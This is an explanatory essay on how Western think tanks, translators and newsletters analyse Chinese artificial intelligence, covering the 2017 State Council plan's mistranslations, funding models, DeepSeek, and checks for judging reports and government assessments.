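# Western analysis of Chinese AI: its institutions, funding and Chinese-language capacity

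## What Western analysis of Chinese AI is and how it grew

Western analysis of Chinese AI is writing, mostly in English with some in other European languages, that describes and assesses artificial intelligence in China. It covers government policy, companies, research and military use. Its readers are officials, legislators, journalists, investors and academics, most of whom cannot read the Chinese documents it is based on. The term "Western" describes these readers more accurately than the writers. For example, Jeffrey Ding, one of the best-known analysts, was born in Shanghai, and the Chinese business publisher Caixin publishes its own news in English.

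Western analysis of Chinese AI includes full translations of regulations, weekly newsletters, news stories, private briefings and long reports with their own datasets. Much of the longer work comes from think tanks, which employ people to study public policy and bring their findings to policymakers. Some think tanks are independent charities and others are part of universities. Few sell enough to cover their costs, so most depend on money from foundations, companies, government departments or rich individuals.

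Most of the Western analysis of Chinese AI that the public sees is open-source analysis, which uses material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as laws, speeches, scientific papers and company filings. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) Graham Webster, who edits the translation project DigiChina, said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that public documents explain a good deal of what the Chinese government is thinking and planning to anyone who reads Chinese, though he granted that the political system is often opaque. He was answering some people in Washington who think the method is hopeless for China because everything important there is secret. Public documents also record some military purchasing. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown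 University, worked through thousands of documents in which the Chinese armed forces sought AI-related goods and services, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Still, open-source analysts can see only what someone in China chose or was required to publish.

In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) observed that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments within a day or two, while English readers had no such service for Chinese developments. He also thought that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI, partly because of sensationalism and interest groups, and partly because they didn't know what engineers in Chinese companies were doing. One of his examples was Tencent, described in headlines as one of China's AI giants. A Chinese essay based on interviews with insiders reported that Tencent's customer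 data was scattered among departments that treated it as their own property, and that very few of its engineers worked only on algorithms. Ding based his claim on his judgement as a translator and on individual cases, and did not measure how common the error was.

### From a Chinese source to a policymaker

A Chinese document reaches a policymaker in Washington or Brussels through a reader who finds it, a translator, an analyst, an editor and a funder. One person often does two or three of these jobs, and small errors along the way can add up.

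Suppose a Chinese city government posts a notice that it will "explore the phased construction" of a computing centre with 10,000 AI chips. A researcher who scans Chinese websites finds the notice with a keyword search but misses a later one that halves the budget. This omission is hard to catch because the people who use the researcher's findings don't know the second notice exists.

Knowing Chinese is not enough to translate official documents accurately, because official Chinese expresses different degrees of commitment and technical terms can mislead. A translator who writes "will build" for "explore the construction of", for example, removes the hedge. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the usual Chinese term for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) translates more directly as "general-purpose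 artificial intelligence", which suggests broad application more than an endpoint.

Next the analyst has to interpret the notice. In our example, the analyst assumes it refers to 10,000 of the best American chips, but an annex specifies a weaker Chinese chip. Avoiding that mistake takes technical Chinese, which is the ability to read Chinese writing on machine learning, chips or technology regulation and judge its claims. The analyst may also mistake one city's ambition for national policy. The editor then cuts the paragraph on uncertainty to save space and writes the headline "China builds giant AI cluster".

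Before anyone else in this case acted, a foundation had paid for a study of loopholes in export controls. These are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly US limits on advanced chips and chip-making tools for China. The report therefore presents the notice as evidence of a loophole, and nobody asks whether the centre would have any customers. The foundation influenced the report by choosing its topic and did not need to edit the text. An aide reads the summary the night before a hearing, and a legislator announces that one Chinese city has 10,000 of America's best chips, although nobody lied and most of the people involved could defend what they did.

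### The 2017 plan and its four translators

The document that first brought the subject to wide attention was the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale Law School, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania published a complete English translation. They belonged to a loose group at different organisations who had begun informally explaining Chinese technology law to others, and DigiChina grew out of that group. The translators signed DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), took responsibility for its errors, gave an address for corrections and put the words they had added in square brackets. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research body on China, reposted their text as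 *In Their Own Words*, so government readers were relying on it too.

The plan, in this English version, has three steps. By 2020 Chinese AI should match advanced levels elsewhere. By 2025 "some technologies and applications" should lead the world. By 2030 China's AI theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels and make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters also admitted that China lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

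The Chinese adjective *zhuyao* can be translated as "primary", "principal" or "major". Mcdonald's Associated Press report, *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017), used "a principal world center", and Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used "a major center". Chinese has no articles, so the grammar does not show whether China meant to be the centre or one of a few.

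Larger errors arose elsewhere in the chain. Caixin's headline had China leading the world by 2025, although the article gave 2030 as the date for becoming a major centre. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said he had read the plan, and his summary, in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), was that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He also thought the plan had come out a month before, when it was more than three months old. His own forecast in the same session was milder. He expected the American lead to last about five years, with China perhaps level by the end. A month later, CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence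 Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) described the plan as an announcement that China would lead the world in AI technology by 2025. The commentary opened with Schmidt's speech, but Caixin's headline had contained much the same mistake since July, so it is uncertain where the commentary's error came from.

A sound translation was freely available by then, so it is hard to blame the language barrier alone. In *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development* (Costigan, 2020), Danit Gal, a researcher on AI ethics who had worked with Chinese technology companies, suggested another cause. Gal said that people read the plan, concluded that China wanted to control the world, and put a "devilish spin" on Chinese policy because it served their interests. Gal offered no test of this claim about their motives.

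The plan's four translators interpreted it differently in Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*. Creemers treated it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", Triolo and Webster looked at the policy world around it and the prospects for leadership, and Kania discussed China's drive for home-grown innovation. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later described these as three different views of the plan's significance.

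### ChinAI and CSET

Ding came to the subject through an internship. He was taking a master's degree in international relations at Oxford when the new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) advertised for interns interested in AI policy, with "Chinese language expertise preferred", as he recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's podcast interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*. He applied, and began the research behind *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, GovAI's 2018 report on China's AI strategy and capabilities. He kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had digested, including a 500-page book on AI strategy by Tencent and a think tank under the industry ministry. He translated parts of the book and emailed them to colleagues. The emails became weekly and then turned into the *ChinAI Newsletter*, which reached its 361st issue in June 2026.

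ChinAI also widened the range of sources beyond the laws, plans and speeches that DigiChina concentrated on. Ding told Costigan that about half of what he translated came from science and technology outlets that publish mainly on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and that about ten of these covered AI closely. Such articles are better evidence of what companies are doing than state plans are, but they are harder to find and verify.

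Both projects were small and gave readers the source itself. CSET, which Georgetown announced in February 2019, was larger and served a policy audience. Its funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed written products and briefings "tailored to policy communities" among the centre's goals in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst in the CIA's open-source unit, and before that worked for the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the US government's Cold War translation service. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

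### Chip controls and DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. According to an account cited by Transformer, several people who had overlapped at CSET did key work on the controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler justified them partly by citing China's wish to become "a world leader" in AI by 2030. That goal came from the 2017 plan, and her wording was much closer to the original than Schmidt's. The controls also made analysts' work more consequential, because estimates of how many chips a Chinese company held, or how good the domestic ones were, now bore on whether a rule was working.

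The general public began paying attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, said R1 matched the latest version of ChatGPT, apparently at a fraction of the cost. In a Bloomberg explainer, *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?*, Rai and Purnell (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app ranked first in the iPhone stores of six countries, including the United States and Britain. On 27 January, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, a stock market record.

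Some of the evidence had been available in English for two months. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024, and that month ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast, had translated a Chinese interview with Liang, as ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* recounts. Ding had complained in 2019 that Westerners overrated Chinese AI, but this time many seem to have underrated it. Inattention to Chinese sources can plausibly cause either mistake.

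ChinaTalk's subscribers grew by 60% in 2025, to 65,000. The supply of analysts may not have kept up. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* says that only "a handful" were working publicly in English on Chinese technology a year after DeepSeek. A CSET researcher quoted in the centre's annual report thought the surprise of DeepSeek had "opened Western eyes but also closed them", because people now took Chinese AI seriously but imagined that large statistical models like DeepSeek's were China's only path to AGI.

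### Core funding and project funding

ChinaTalk is short of staff partly because it accepts only certain kinds of funding. An organisation can spend core funding, also called unrestricted funding, on any work it chooses, while project funding is tied to an agreed question or product. Suppose a foundation gives a think tank $300,000. If the grant is core funding, the director can drop a study of Chinese robotics the week DeepSeek releases R1 and move everyone to work on DeepSeek. If the grant is project funding for the robotics study, the director has to renegotiate it or pay for the DeepSeek work from another budget.

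ChinaTalk accepts only unrestricted money. Its founder complains that funders expect long reports and small events, so think-tank staff write newsletters and record podcasts in their own time, and the long reports are out of date when they appear. The founder also says that refusing project money has slowed ChinaTalk's hiring. These claims come from a post that also asked for donations, but the trade-off seems plausible.

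Project funding also has advantages. It gives the funder a definite answer and the public something specific to check, and it can pay for slow work, such as building a dataset, that an organisation keeping up with the news would not have time for. Its weakness is that someone sets the question before anyone has read the sources. Core funding still leaves an organisation dependent on its funder, who can decline to renew it. The two kinds of funding are also hard to separate in practice. Webster said in 2020 that a Ford Foundation grant would "keep the lights on" at DigiChina for two years while it built its open-access library. Stanford might call that a project grant, but for DigiChina it served much the same purpose as core funding.

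### What to ask of a report

A careful user of a report on Chinese AI can put these questions to it, roughly in this order:

1. Who wrote it, and for what sort of organisation: a research centre, a newsletter, a company?
2. If the writers work for a government, what could they see that outsiders cannot, and what did they have to leave out of the public version?
3. Which Chinese texts does it rest on, who translated them, and did a second person check the translation against the original?
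4. Could anyone on the team read technical Chinese, or did one person know the language and another the technology?
5. Did a machine do any of the translating, and would anybody have noticed a mistake?
6. Who paid, and was it core or project money?
7. Which policy question did someone want answered, and by when?
8. Where did the conclusion go afterwards, and did its caveats go with it?
9. How good is the evidence that any of this changed the findings? A report with an interested funder and no Chinese speaker on the staff may still be right.

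## Identify who wrote the assessment: research centres and newsletters

Readers can learn a lot about a report from who published it. A research centre with a data team can sort thousands of Chinese documents, but it may take months to publish. A newsletter writer can translate a Chinese article the week it appears, often without anyone else checking the translation before publication. Neither is more reliable in general. Reliability depends more on how many of the staff read Chinese, whether they can visit China, who reviews their drafts and whom they write for.

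### CSET

CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people in July 2026, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates. The other 49 roughly match the size of the staff in 2021, although demand for work on Chinese AI has grown greatly since then. Eleven of the 49 work in data science, data research or software. Only three have a title or one-line description that mentions China or translation: William Hannas, the lead analyst; Huey-Meei Chang, a senior specialist in Chinese science and technology; and Ben Murphy, the translation manager.

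The real number of staff who read Chinese is almost certainly higher. Helen Toner, the executive director, spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Mandarin and the local AI industry, but her one-line entry doesn't mention it. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner told the newsletter's founder, Jordan Schneider, that CSET has China specialists "woven throughout our team". Anyone commissioning work from the centre should still ask which members of the proposed team will read the Chinese sources themselves.

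CSET has seven research teams, and two of them do much of the work on China. The Applications team studies how the Chinese military adopts AI, including through its purchasing contracts. The Peer Watch team follows technology transfer (how China acquires foreign know-how) and Chinese research aimed at AGI. The other five cover cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance, the workforce and data, with China as one subject among several.

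CSET differs from a newsletter mainly because it has a data team. The team runs free online tools, including a Map of Science, which groups research papers by subject, and a Supply Chain Explorer, which shows where China has advanced in chip manufacturing and where the United States is still well ahead. For 2026, CSET planned to add technical data on more than 2,000 advanced chips, a tool for exploring patents, and Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract details from scientific papers and spot new areas of research.

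Much of this work is entity resolution, the dull but important task of working out which names in a dataset refer to the same organisation. Toner's example was that "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both Google. A Chinese company might appear under its Chinese name, an English brand and the names of several subsidiaries. An analyst who counts these as separate companies will make the industry look more fragmented than it is. According to Toner, CSET's team did far better with language models than with earlier methods, after testing which models to use and validating the results. Checking that the data are right still takes a team, although Schneider pointed out in the same conversation that one person can now make a data visualisation in two hours that once seemed to need a CSET-sized budget.

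Georgetown appointed Toner interim executive director of CSET from 2 September 2025, in place of Dewey Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still had the interim title at a Senate hearing in April 2026 but no longer had it by July. Cara LaPointe became director of analysis in the autumn of 2025. She had run strategic assessment for the US Navy Department, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. The new leaders carried out a strategic review and chose four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in US national security, Project ATLAS, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. The last of these is partly a change of direction. Toner told Schneider that most of the staff were not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is close and will change everything) and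 that CSET was hiring someone to work on frontier systems.

CSET writes mainly for American officials, and its staff seek them out for briefings. In October 2025 it set up an advisory board whose six founding members included Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department when the 2022 chip rules came out. This connection is useful to know about when reading CSET's work on those rules, but it is not evidence that Estevez has influenced any of it.

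A CSET finding should be attributed to its authors by name, not to CSET as a whole. In a question-and-answer page on her appointment, Toner said that CSET has no house view and that its researchers can disagree even on hot-button issues. In a 2023 article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao argued that Chinese models were further behind Western ones than many observers thought. In 2025 the Peer Watch team warned in several reports that China was aggressively pursuing AGI by many routes at once. Both claims could be right, since a country can be behind and still trying hard, but a legislator who read only the article might well vote differently from one who read only the reports.

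### MERICS and China's sanctions

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), in Berlin, studies only contemporary China. Devex's undated profile, *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)*, lists about 20 full-time researchers and calls it the largest European institute of its kind. AI is a small part of its work. MERICS's *Digital China* names five experts, and only two, Rebecca Arcesati and Wendy Chang, list AI among their subjects. The others cover subjects such as chips, hacking, research collaboration and the Chinese legal system.

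According to MERICS's *Transparency*, the institute had a budget of about €3.96 million in 2024. Stiftung Mercator, the private German foundation that owns it, provided 52.6%. About 6% came from 56 member organisations, 32 public and 24 private, which pay for privileged access to the institute's expertise. The intended readers are therefore European governments and companies, and some of the institute's work goes to members first or to members only.

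MERICS's *Governance* sets stricter rules than many think tanks publish. The institute promises to refuse money from anyone who seeks to control its findings, keep sole editorial control and follow the German Research Foundation's guidelines on scientific practice, but an outsider can't easily check whether it does. The head of the German foreign ministry's Asia-Pacific division sits on its advisory board, which suggests how close the institute is to its main audience. MERICS's sourcing is easier to check. Its June 2026 brief, *Outbound investment protections + Expanded export controls + Xi in Pyongyang*, gave the sources for an item on Chinese technology controls, including a Commerce Ministry decision under its Chinese title, so anyone who reads Chinese can quickly find the original.

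MERICS has much worse access to China than to Berlin. On 22 March 2021, after the EU had sanctioned officials in Xinjiang, China sanctioned ten people and four organisations in the EU, including MERICS. The measures banned those affected from entering Chinese territory (European Parliament, *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*, 2025). MERICS analysts therefore have to rely on documents, calls, and meetings outside China. The documents are also becoming harder to get, and MERICS published a report on this problem in 2024. The institute's owner, Stiftung Mercator, has an office in Beijing, though.

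Relations have shown signs of improving. Lo reports in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* that an unofficial Chinese delegation, including a former ambassador, later met MERICS on a visit to Europe and is understood to have discussed rolling back the sanctions. The EU undercut the approach by agreeing to extend its own sanctions at about the same time. In spring 2025 China lifted its sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament. MERICS stayed on the list, as Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reported that May. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), a group of legislators critical of Beijing, complained in its *Statement on the Partial Lifting of Unjust Sanctions* that China had lifted sanctions on serving politicians but not on researchers.

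The sanctions on MERICS still stood in May 2025, the last date for which there is a clear report. Their status at the end of 2026 is less certain because Beijing doesn't always announce when it lifts sanctions. World Trade Scanner, a small trade news site, reported in *China–Netherlands Trade Reset, Sanctions on Dutch Minister Lifted* (2026) that China had quietly lifted its 2021 sanctions on the Dutch politician Sjoerd Sjoerdsma before a planned trade mission. Anyone who needs to know, such as a company thinking of sending MERICS staff to Shanghai, can ask the institute directly.

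The sanctions could make MERICS less trustworthy, since its analysts can't visit China and sceptics may suspect them of resentment. They could also make its analysts more candid, since analysts who need a Chinese visa have a reason to write cautiously and sanctioned ones have little left to lose. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### Other research centres

At most of the other well-known centres, one or two people work on Chinese AI, so a centre's size is a poor guide to its expertise in the subject.

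The China centre at Brookings, a large Washington think tank, covers elite politics, Taiwan, trade and much else. In October 2025 it hired Kyle Chan, who also writes the newsletter *High Capacity*, to concentrate on Chinese technology and industrial policy. The typical products in Brookings' *Our 2025 Year in Review* (2025) are short essays, magazine articles and public events, some of them with members of Congress. Twice a year the centre also holds a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University's security studies centre, in which experts meet without formally representing their governments. The two most recent meetings were in Munich and Dubai. Americans who attend can ask Chinese specialists what they mean by a phrase, a form of access that CSET and MERICS may lack. But those specialists have chosen to take part and know that their own government may hear of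 what they say.

Matt Sheehan was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as of September 2026. He specialises in how Chinese rules come about, identifying the officials, scholars and companies that influenced a regulation between the first idea and the final text. This work is very useful for judging whether a Chinese rule will last.

CNAS, where Eric Schmidt gave his mistaken summary of the 2017 plan, is closer to government. In February 2026 it announced the return of Nathaniel Fick, its chief executive from 2009 to 2012 and the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy from 2022 to 2025 (CNAS, 2026). People like Fick know what officials need and how a policy gets through a department, but reading a Chinese procurement notice is a different skill. A reader should check which of the two a particular CNAS report depended on.

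RAND, a much larger research organisation with long ties to the US military, now has what Toner called a "huge" effort on emerging technology and national security. Toner saw this, and the translations and data graphics that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) now publishes, as signs that others had adopted CSET's model. RAND's resemblance to CSET isn't surprising, because Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's president in 2022.

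Stanford contributes mainly through DigiChina, which publishes translations and forums in which several specialists each briefly interpret the same Chinese text. These forums, such as one in 2025 on a Politburo session about AI, are unusually good at showing a non-specialist where the experts disagree. Leiden, in the Netherlands, is known in this field largely for Rogier Creemers, one of the four translators of the 2017 plan, so its output depends heavily on one scholar's time. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra, which depends on government money, does more counting than translating. Its best-known work on the subject ranks countries by their share of highly cited papers in each technology, which measures research fairly well but is a weak guide to products or military strength.

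A centre can also keep its reputation after the researchers who earned it have left. Cole McFaul wrote in *Foreign Policy* in October 2025 about CSET's findings on Chinese military contracts, and was no longer on the centre's staff list the following July. Any centre can lose researchers to funding cuts or new jobs, so it is worth checking the current staff page before citing a centre's reputation or calling about a three-year-old report.

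### Newsletters

ChinaTalk, the largest newsletter on the subject, began as a graduate student's project in a dormitory at Peking University. Schneider has worked on it full time since 2023. In 2025 it published more than 150 written editions on Chinese AI companies, policy and uses, and about 100 podcast episodes, each with 10,000 to 15,000 listens, according to ChinaTalk. Its 65,000 subscribers were nearly twice the number of the next-largest think-tank newsletter on Substack, the publishing platform it uses. Brookings and two other big think tanks each had about 200,000 email subscribers after two decades. Some ChinaTalk subscribers may not read it, but the audience is large for such a small organisation and includes powerful people. Schneider's *What is ChinaTalk?* includes endorsements from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and H. R. McMaster, who held the job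 under President Trump.

ChinaTalk is free to read and gets its money from advertisers, foundations and individual donors. *What's Next for ChinaTalk*, from early 2025, named Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, and a fund for AI safety projects among ChinaTalk's supporters. ChinaTalk had just hired its first two full-time employees and hoped to have at least five by mid-year. By the end of 2025 it had four named analysts besides Schneider. One of them, Nick Corvino, came on a one-year fellowship paid for entirely by Tarbell, a programme for journalists who cover AI. Such funding departs slightly from ChinaTalk's rule about unrestricted funding, since Tarbell wanted a reporter on AI, but Corvino said he was free to choose the questions. In November 2026, Reletter's directory page *ChinaTalk* listed 18 authors, six of whom described themselves as working at ChinaTalk. Most of the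 rest appear to be occasional contributors.

ChinAI is more scholarly and still largely Ding's own work. A typical issue summarises a Chinese article, links to a full translation and adds a few comments. Ding also returns to old subjects, which few people in this field have time to do. A 2025 issue, for example, examined whether the makers of three Chinese AI safety tests had abandoned them. Guests write some issues. In one from 2024, Saad Siddiqui compared two versions of an AI law proposed by Chinese experts, showing what the drafters had changed their minds about.

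*Recode China AI*, by Tony Peng, is closer to a news service. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), the digest for one quiet week in October, drew on 132 stories, 68 of them in Chinese. An AI agent compiles and drafts most of the digest, and Peng checks the facts and edits the text. To his credit, he tells readers this at the top. That issue also reported that sources disagreed about how much money DeepSeek was raising, which a shorter summary would probably have left out. The digest is useful for finding out that something has happened, but a single editor can't look very deeply into 132 stories.

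Newsletters publish quickly because few people have to approve each issue. On 13 September 2026, after DeepSeek had released a new model, one of its researchers, Liu Shengyu, wrote a personal blog post about the future of work and the race between AI companies. The post spread widely in China. By 18 September, ChinaTalk had published *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), which translated long passages of the post and analysed it. A think tank would normally send a draft to colleagues, then to outside reviewers, then to an editor and a designer. By the time it published, interest in Liu's post might have faded.

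Formal review also takes a lot of a small staff's time. If ChinaTalk asked a second person to spend one working day checking each of its 150 editions, the work would take up about two-thirds of a full-time job, in an organisation of around five people. Refusing project money keeps ChinaTalk's staff small, which in turn keeps its review light.

Newsletters rely on readers instead of reviewers to catch errors. Zhang linked to Liu's original post and gave key terms in Chinese, so thousands of readers could have complained about a mistranslation. This works well for popular items when readers have access to the original. It works much less well for claims based on private conversations, or for errors that most subscribers would like to believe.

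### Concordia AI, which writes from inside China

Concordia AI is a Beijing AI safety organisation that writes in English about what Chinese companies, scholars and officials are doing to make AI safe. Its main publications for foreigners are the report series *State of AI Safety in China* and the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. For many Western readers it is the first and sometimes the only source on the subject. *China x AI Reference list* (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025) is a long annotated reading list for people who want to learn about AI policy in China. Its part on domestic governance refers to Concordia AI's work at least eight times, CSET's five times and ChinAI's four times. AI safety is one of the list's main interests, so the count somewhat overstates Concordia AI's prominence, but it does show how much foreigners rely on a single organisation.

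Its location is an advantage because staff can go to Chinese conferences, talk to researchers in person and hear which official documents people take seriously. MERICS can do none of this in China, and American analysts can do it only on occasional trips. Toner's five-day visit to Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference was her first in years.

The disadvantage is that Concordia AI is subject to Chinese law. The counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 covers documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to justify caution about military AI, chip smuggling or quarrels among officials. In the blog post, for example, Liu broke off partway through a comparison of possible futures, remarking that the passage might otherwise not get past the censors. Readers of the post therefore know that something is missing, but an organisation with staff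 and official contacts to protect is more likely to leave the subject out altogether, and foreign readers then have no way to notice.

None of this makes Concordia AI's publications false. Most of them describe public documents such as standards, laws and research papers, which anyone can look up, and Concordia has good reason to describe them correctly because Chinese readers would spot mistakes. The risk lies more in what it chooses to emphasise. An organisation that promotes AI safety in China, and needs good relations with the people it describes, may give more space to a promising standard than to the companies that ignore it. A reader can rely on Concordia for what a Chinese safety rule contains, but needs other sources on whether anyone enforces the rule and on what the military is doing.

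### How many analysts are there?

This table compares the producers for which staff numbers or working methods are clearest.

| Producer | People | Access to China | Typical product | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 49 resident staff, at least 3 of them China or translation specialists | Published documents and data, occasional visits | Long reports, datasets, briefings | US officials and Congress |
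| MERICS | About 20 researchers, 5 on digital China | Under entry ban at last report (May 2025) | Reports, short briefs, advice to members | European governments and companies |
| Brookings' China centre | 1 fellow hired for Chinese technology | Twice-yearly talks with Tsinghua, held abroad | Essays, events | US policymakers and the educated public |
| ChinaTalk | About 6 | Chinese websites, interviews | Newsletter, podcast | Washington and the technology industry |
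| ChinAI | 1, with guests | Chinese articles | Translation with comments | Researchers and analysts |
| *Recode China AI* | 1, with an AI agent | Chinese and English news | Weekly digest | People who follow Chinese companies |
| Concordia AI | A Beijing team | Lives and works there | Reports and newsletter on AI safety | Foreign safety researchers and officials |

ChinaTalk has emphasised how small these numbers are. In early 2025 it said that "maybe three people" were writing full time in English on China's AI industry. At the end of the year it made a broader claim, that only a handful of analysts were working publicly in English on China and technology. ChinaTalk was raising money both times, so it had an obvious interest in making its work look rare.

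A rough count suggests that the broader claim is too low. Between late 2025 and November 2026, ChinaTalk had Schneider and four analysts. MERICS had four people whose listed subjects include technology. CSET had at least three who publish on Chinese technology: Hannas, Chang and Sam Bresnick, who wrote with McFaul about the military contracts. Ding, Peng, Kyle Chan, Sheehan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab bring the total to 18. That leaves out RAND, Stanford, ASPI, Concordia AI, journalists and most academics, so the true figure must be much higher. The journalist Derek Thompson took two weeks to call and email a dozen experts about how China thinks about AI (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*).

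The narrower claim may well have been about right. Most of the 18 divide their time. Ding has academic work, Chan covers industrial policy as a whole, and two of the four at MERICS don't list AI as a subject. Very few people work full time on what Chinese AI companies are doing and publish in English. Europe is short of China specialists of every kind and has even fewer who know about AI. MERICS's *Profiling European countries' resilience towards China* (2026), an audit of eleven countries, describes Prague as a hub because it has 12 China-focused think-tank experts, which puts Czechia behind only Germany and Sweden.

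These people's overlapping affiliations are a more practical worry than the exact number. By November 2026 Corvino was writing for ChinaTalk and doing research for Carnegie. Chan works at Brookings and writes *High Capacity*. Schneider used to be a fellow at CNAS. Thompson's article gives four people's answers to its first question, including Schneider's and Qian's, and Qian's came from an essay in ChinaTalk. An official who reads the article, then a Carnegie paper, then ChinaTalk may think that three independent sources agree, when the same few people have been reading and editing one another's work. Their agreement is still worth something because they are well informed, but it shouldn't be counted three times.

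Members of the group do disagree about AGI, however. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders judge each AI development without assuming that it leads to AGI, while Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, and describes himself as an outlier for thinking so. When a new report addresses a known disagreement like this one, it is worth finding out which side its author was on before the research began.

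### How to place an unfamiliar report

When a 40-page report on Chinese AI data centres arrives from an unfamiliar institute, half an hour is usually enough to find out who is behind it. The steps below cover the people before the evidence because the people are quicker to check.

1. **Look up the authors.** Find two or three earlier pieces by each of them. A published translation under an author's own name is the best quick evidence that the author reads Chinese, and a year in Beijing is weaker evidence. Look also for an old prediction and see how it turned out. If nobody on the team has written about China before, find out who read the Chinese sources.

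2. **Look up the institution.** Its staff page will show whether it has data specialists, translators or neither, and whether the authors still work there. Check whether they have a second employer. Then see whom the institute briefs and what else it publishes. If all of its earlier work is about American electricity policy, the chapter on China may be there mainly to make the case for more power stations.

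3. **Find out who reviewed the draft.** Acknowledgements often name outside readers. Wagner and colleagues, for example, thank three people for comments on their reading list, one of whom is Ding. The useful question is whether any reviewer could have caught a mistake in Chinese, since five eminent economists could approve a report built on a mistranslated word. For a newsletter, look for links to the originals and for published corrections.

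4. **Read the method before the conclusions.** A good one gives the number of documents, the dates they cover, how the authors searched for them and who translated them. Peng needs only a sentence to explain what the AI agent does and what he does himself, so lack of space is no excuse. If a report claims that China is building 50 data centres and doesn't say how the authors counted them, treat the number as an informed guess at best.

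A report can fail one of these checks and still be worth using. A newcomer who explains their method clearly and links to every source may be safer to rely on than a famous analyst who does neither. If the authors have no record on China and don't explain their method, someone who reads Chinese should check at least the two or three sources that the main conclusion depends on before anyone repeats that conclusion to a minister.

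## Weigh assessments by government analysts

The half-hour check works badly on government assessments of Chinese AI because intelligence agencies don't name their analysts and seldom describe their methods. A reader can still work out what kind of assessment is being cited. "The US government has found" may refer to an agency's secret estimate, a vote by appointed commissioners, a document by a politician's staff or a test score, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

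### What kind of claim is it?

Intelligence judgements estimate things analysts can't observe directly, such as another government's intentions. The US intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment of March 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. American intelligence standards define "almost certainly" as a probability of 95% to 99%. The agencies gave no evidence for this judgement in the public version, but readers can compare it with the 2017 plan, whose goal for 2030 doesn't mention displacing anyone. The agencies may have secret evidence of that aim, or they may have read the public text much as Eric Schmidt did.

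Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, and party leaders in both chambers choose its 12 members. Its staff write research chapters, and it holds public hearings and publishes the testimony, so readers can check much of its evidence. But its recommendations also depend on the commissioners' values and appetite for risk. For example, its 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI could be unwise even if every fact in the accompanying chapter were right.

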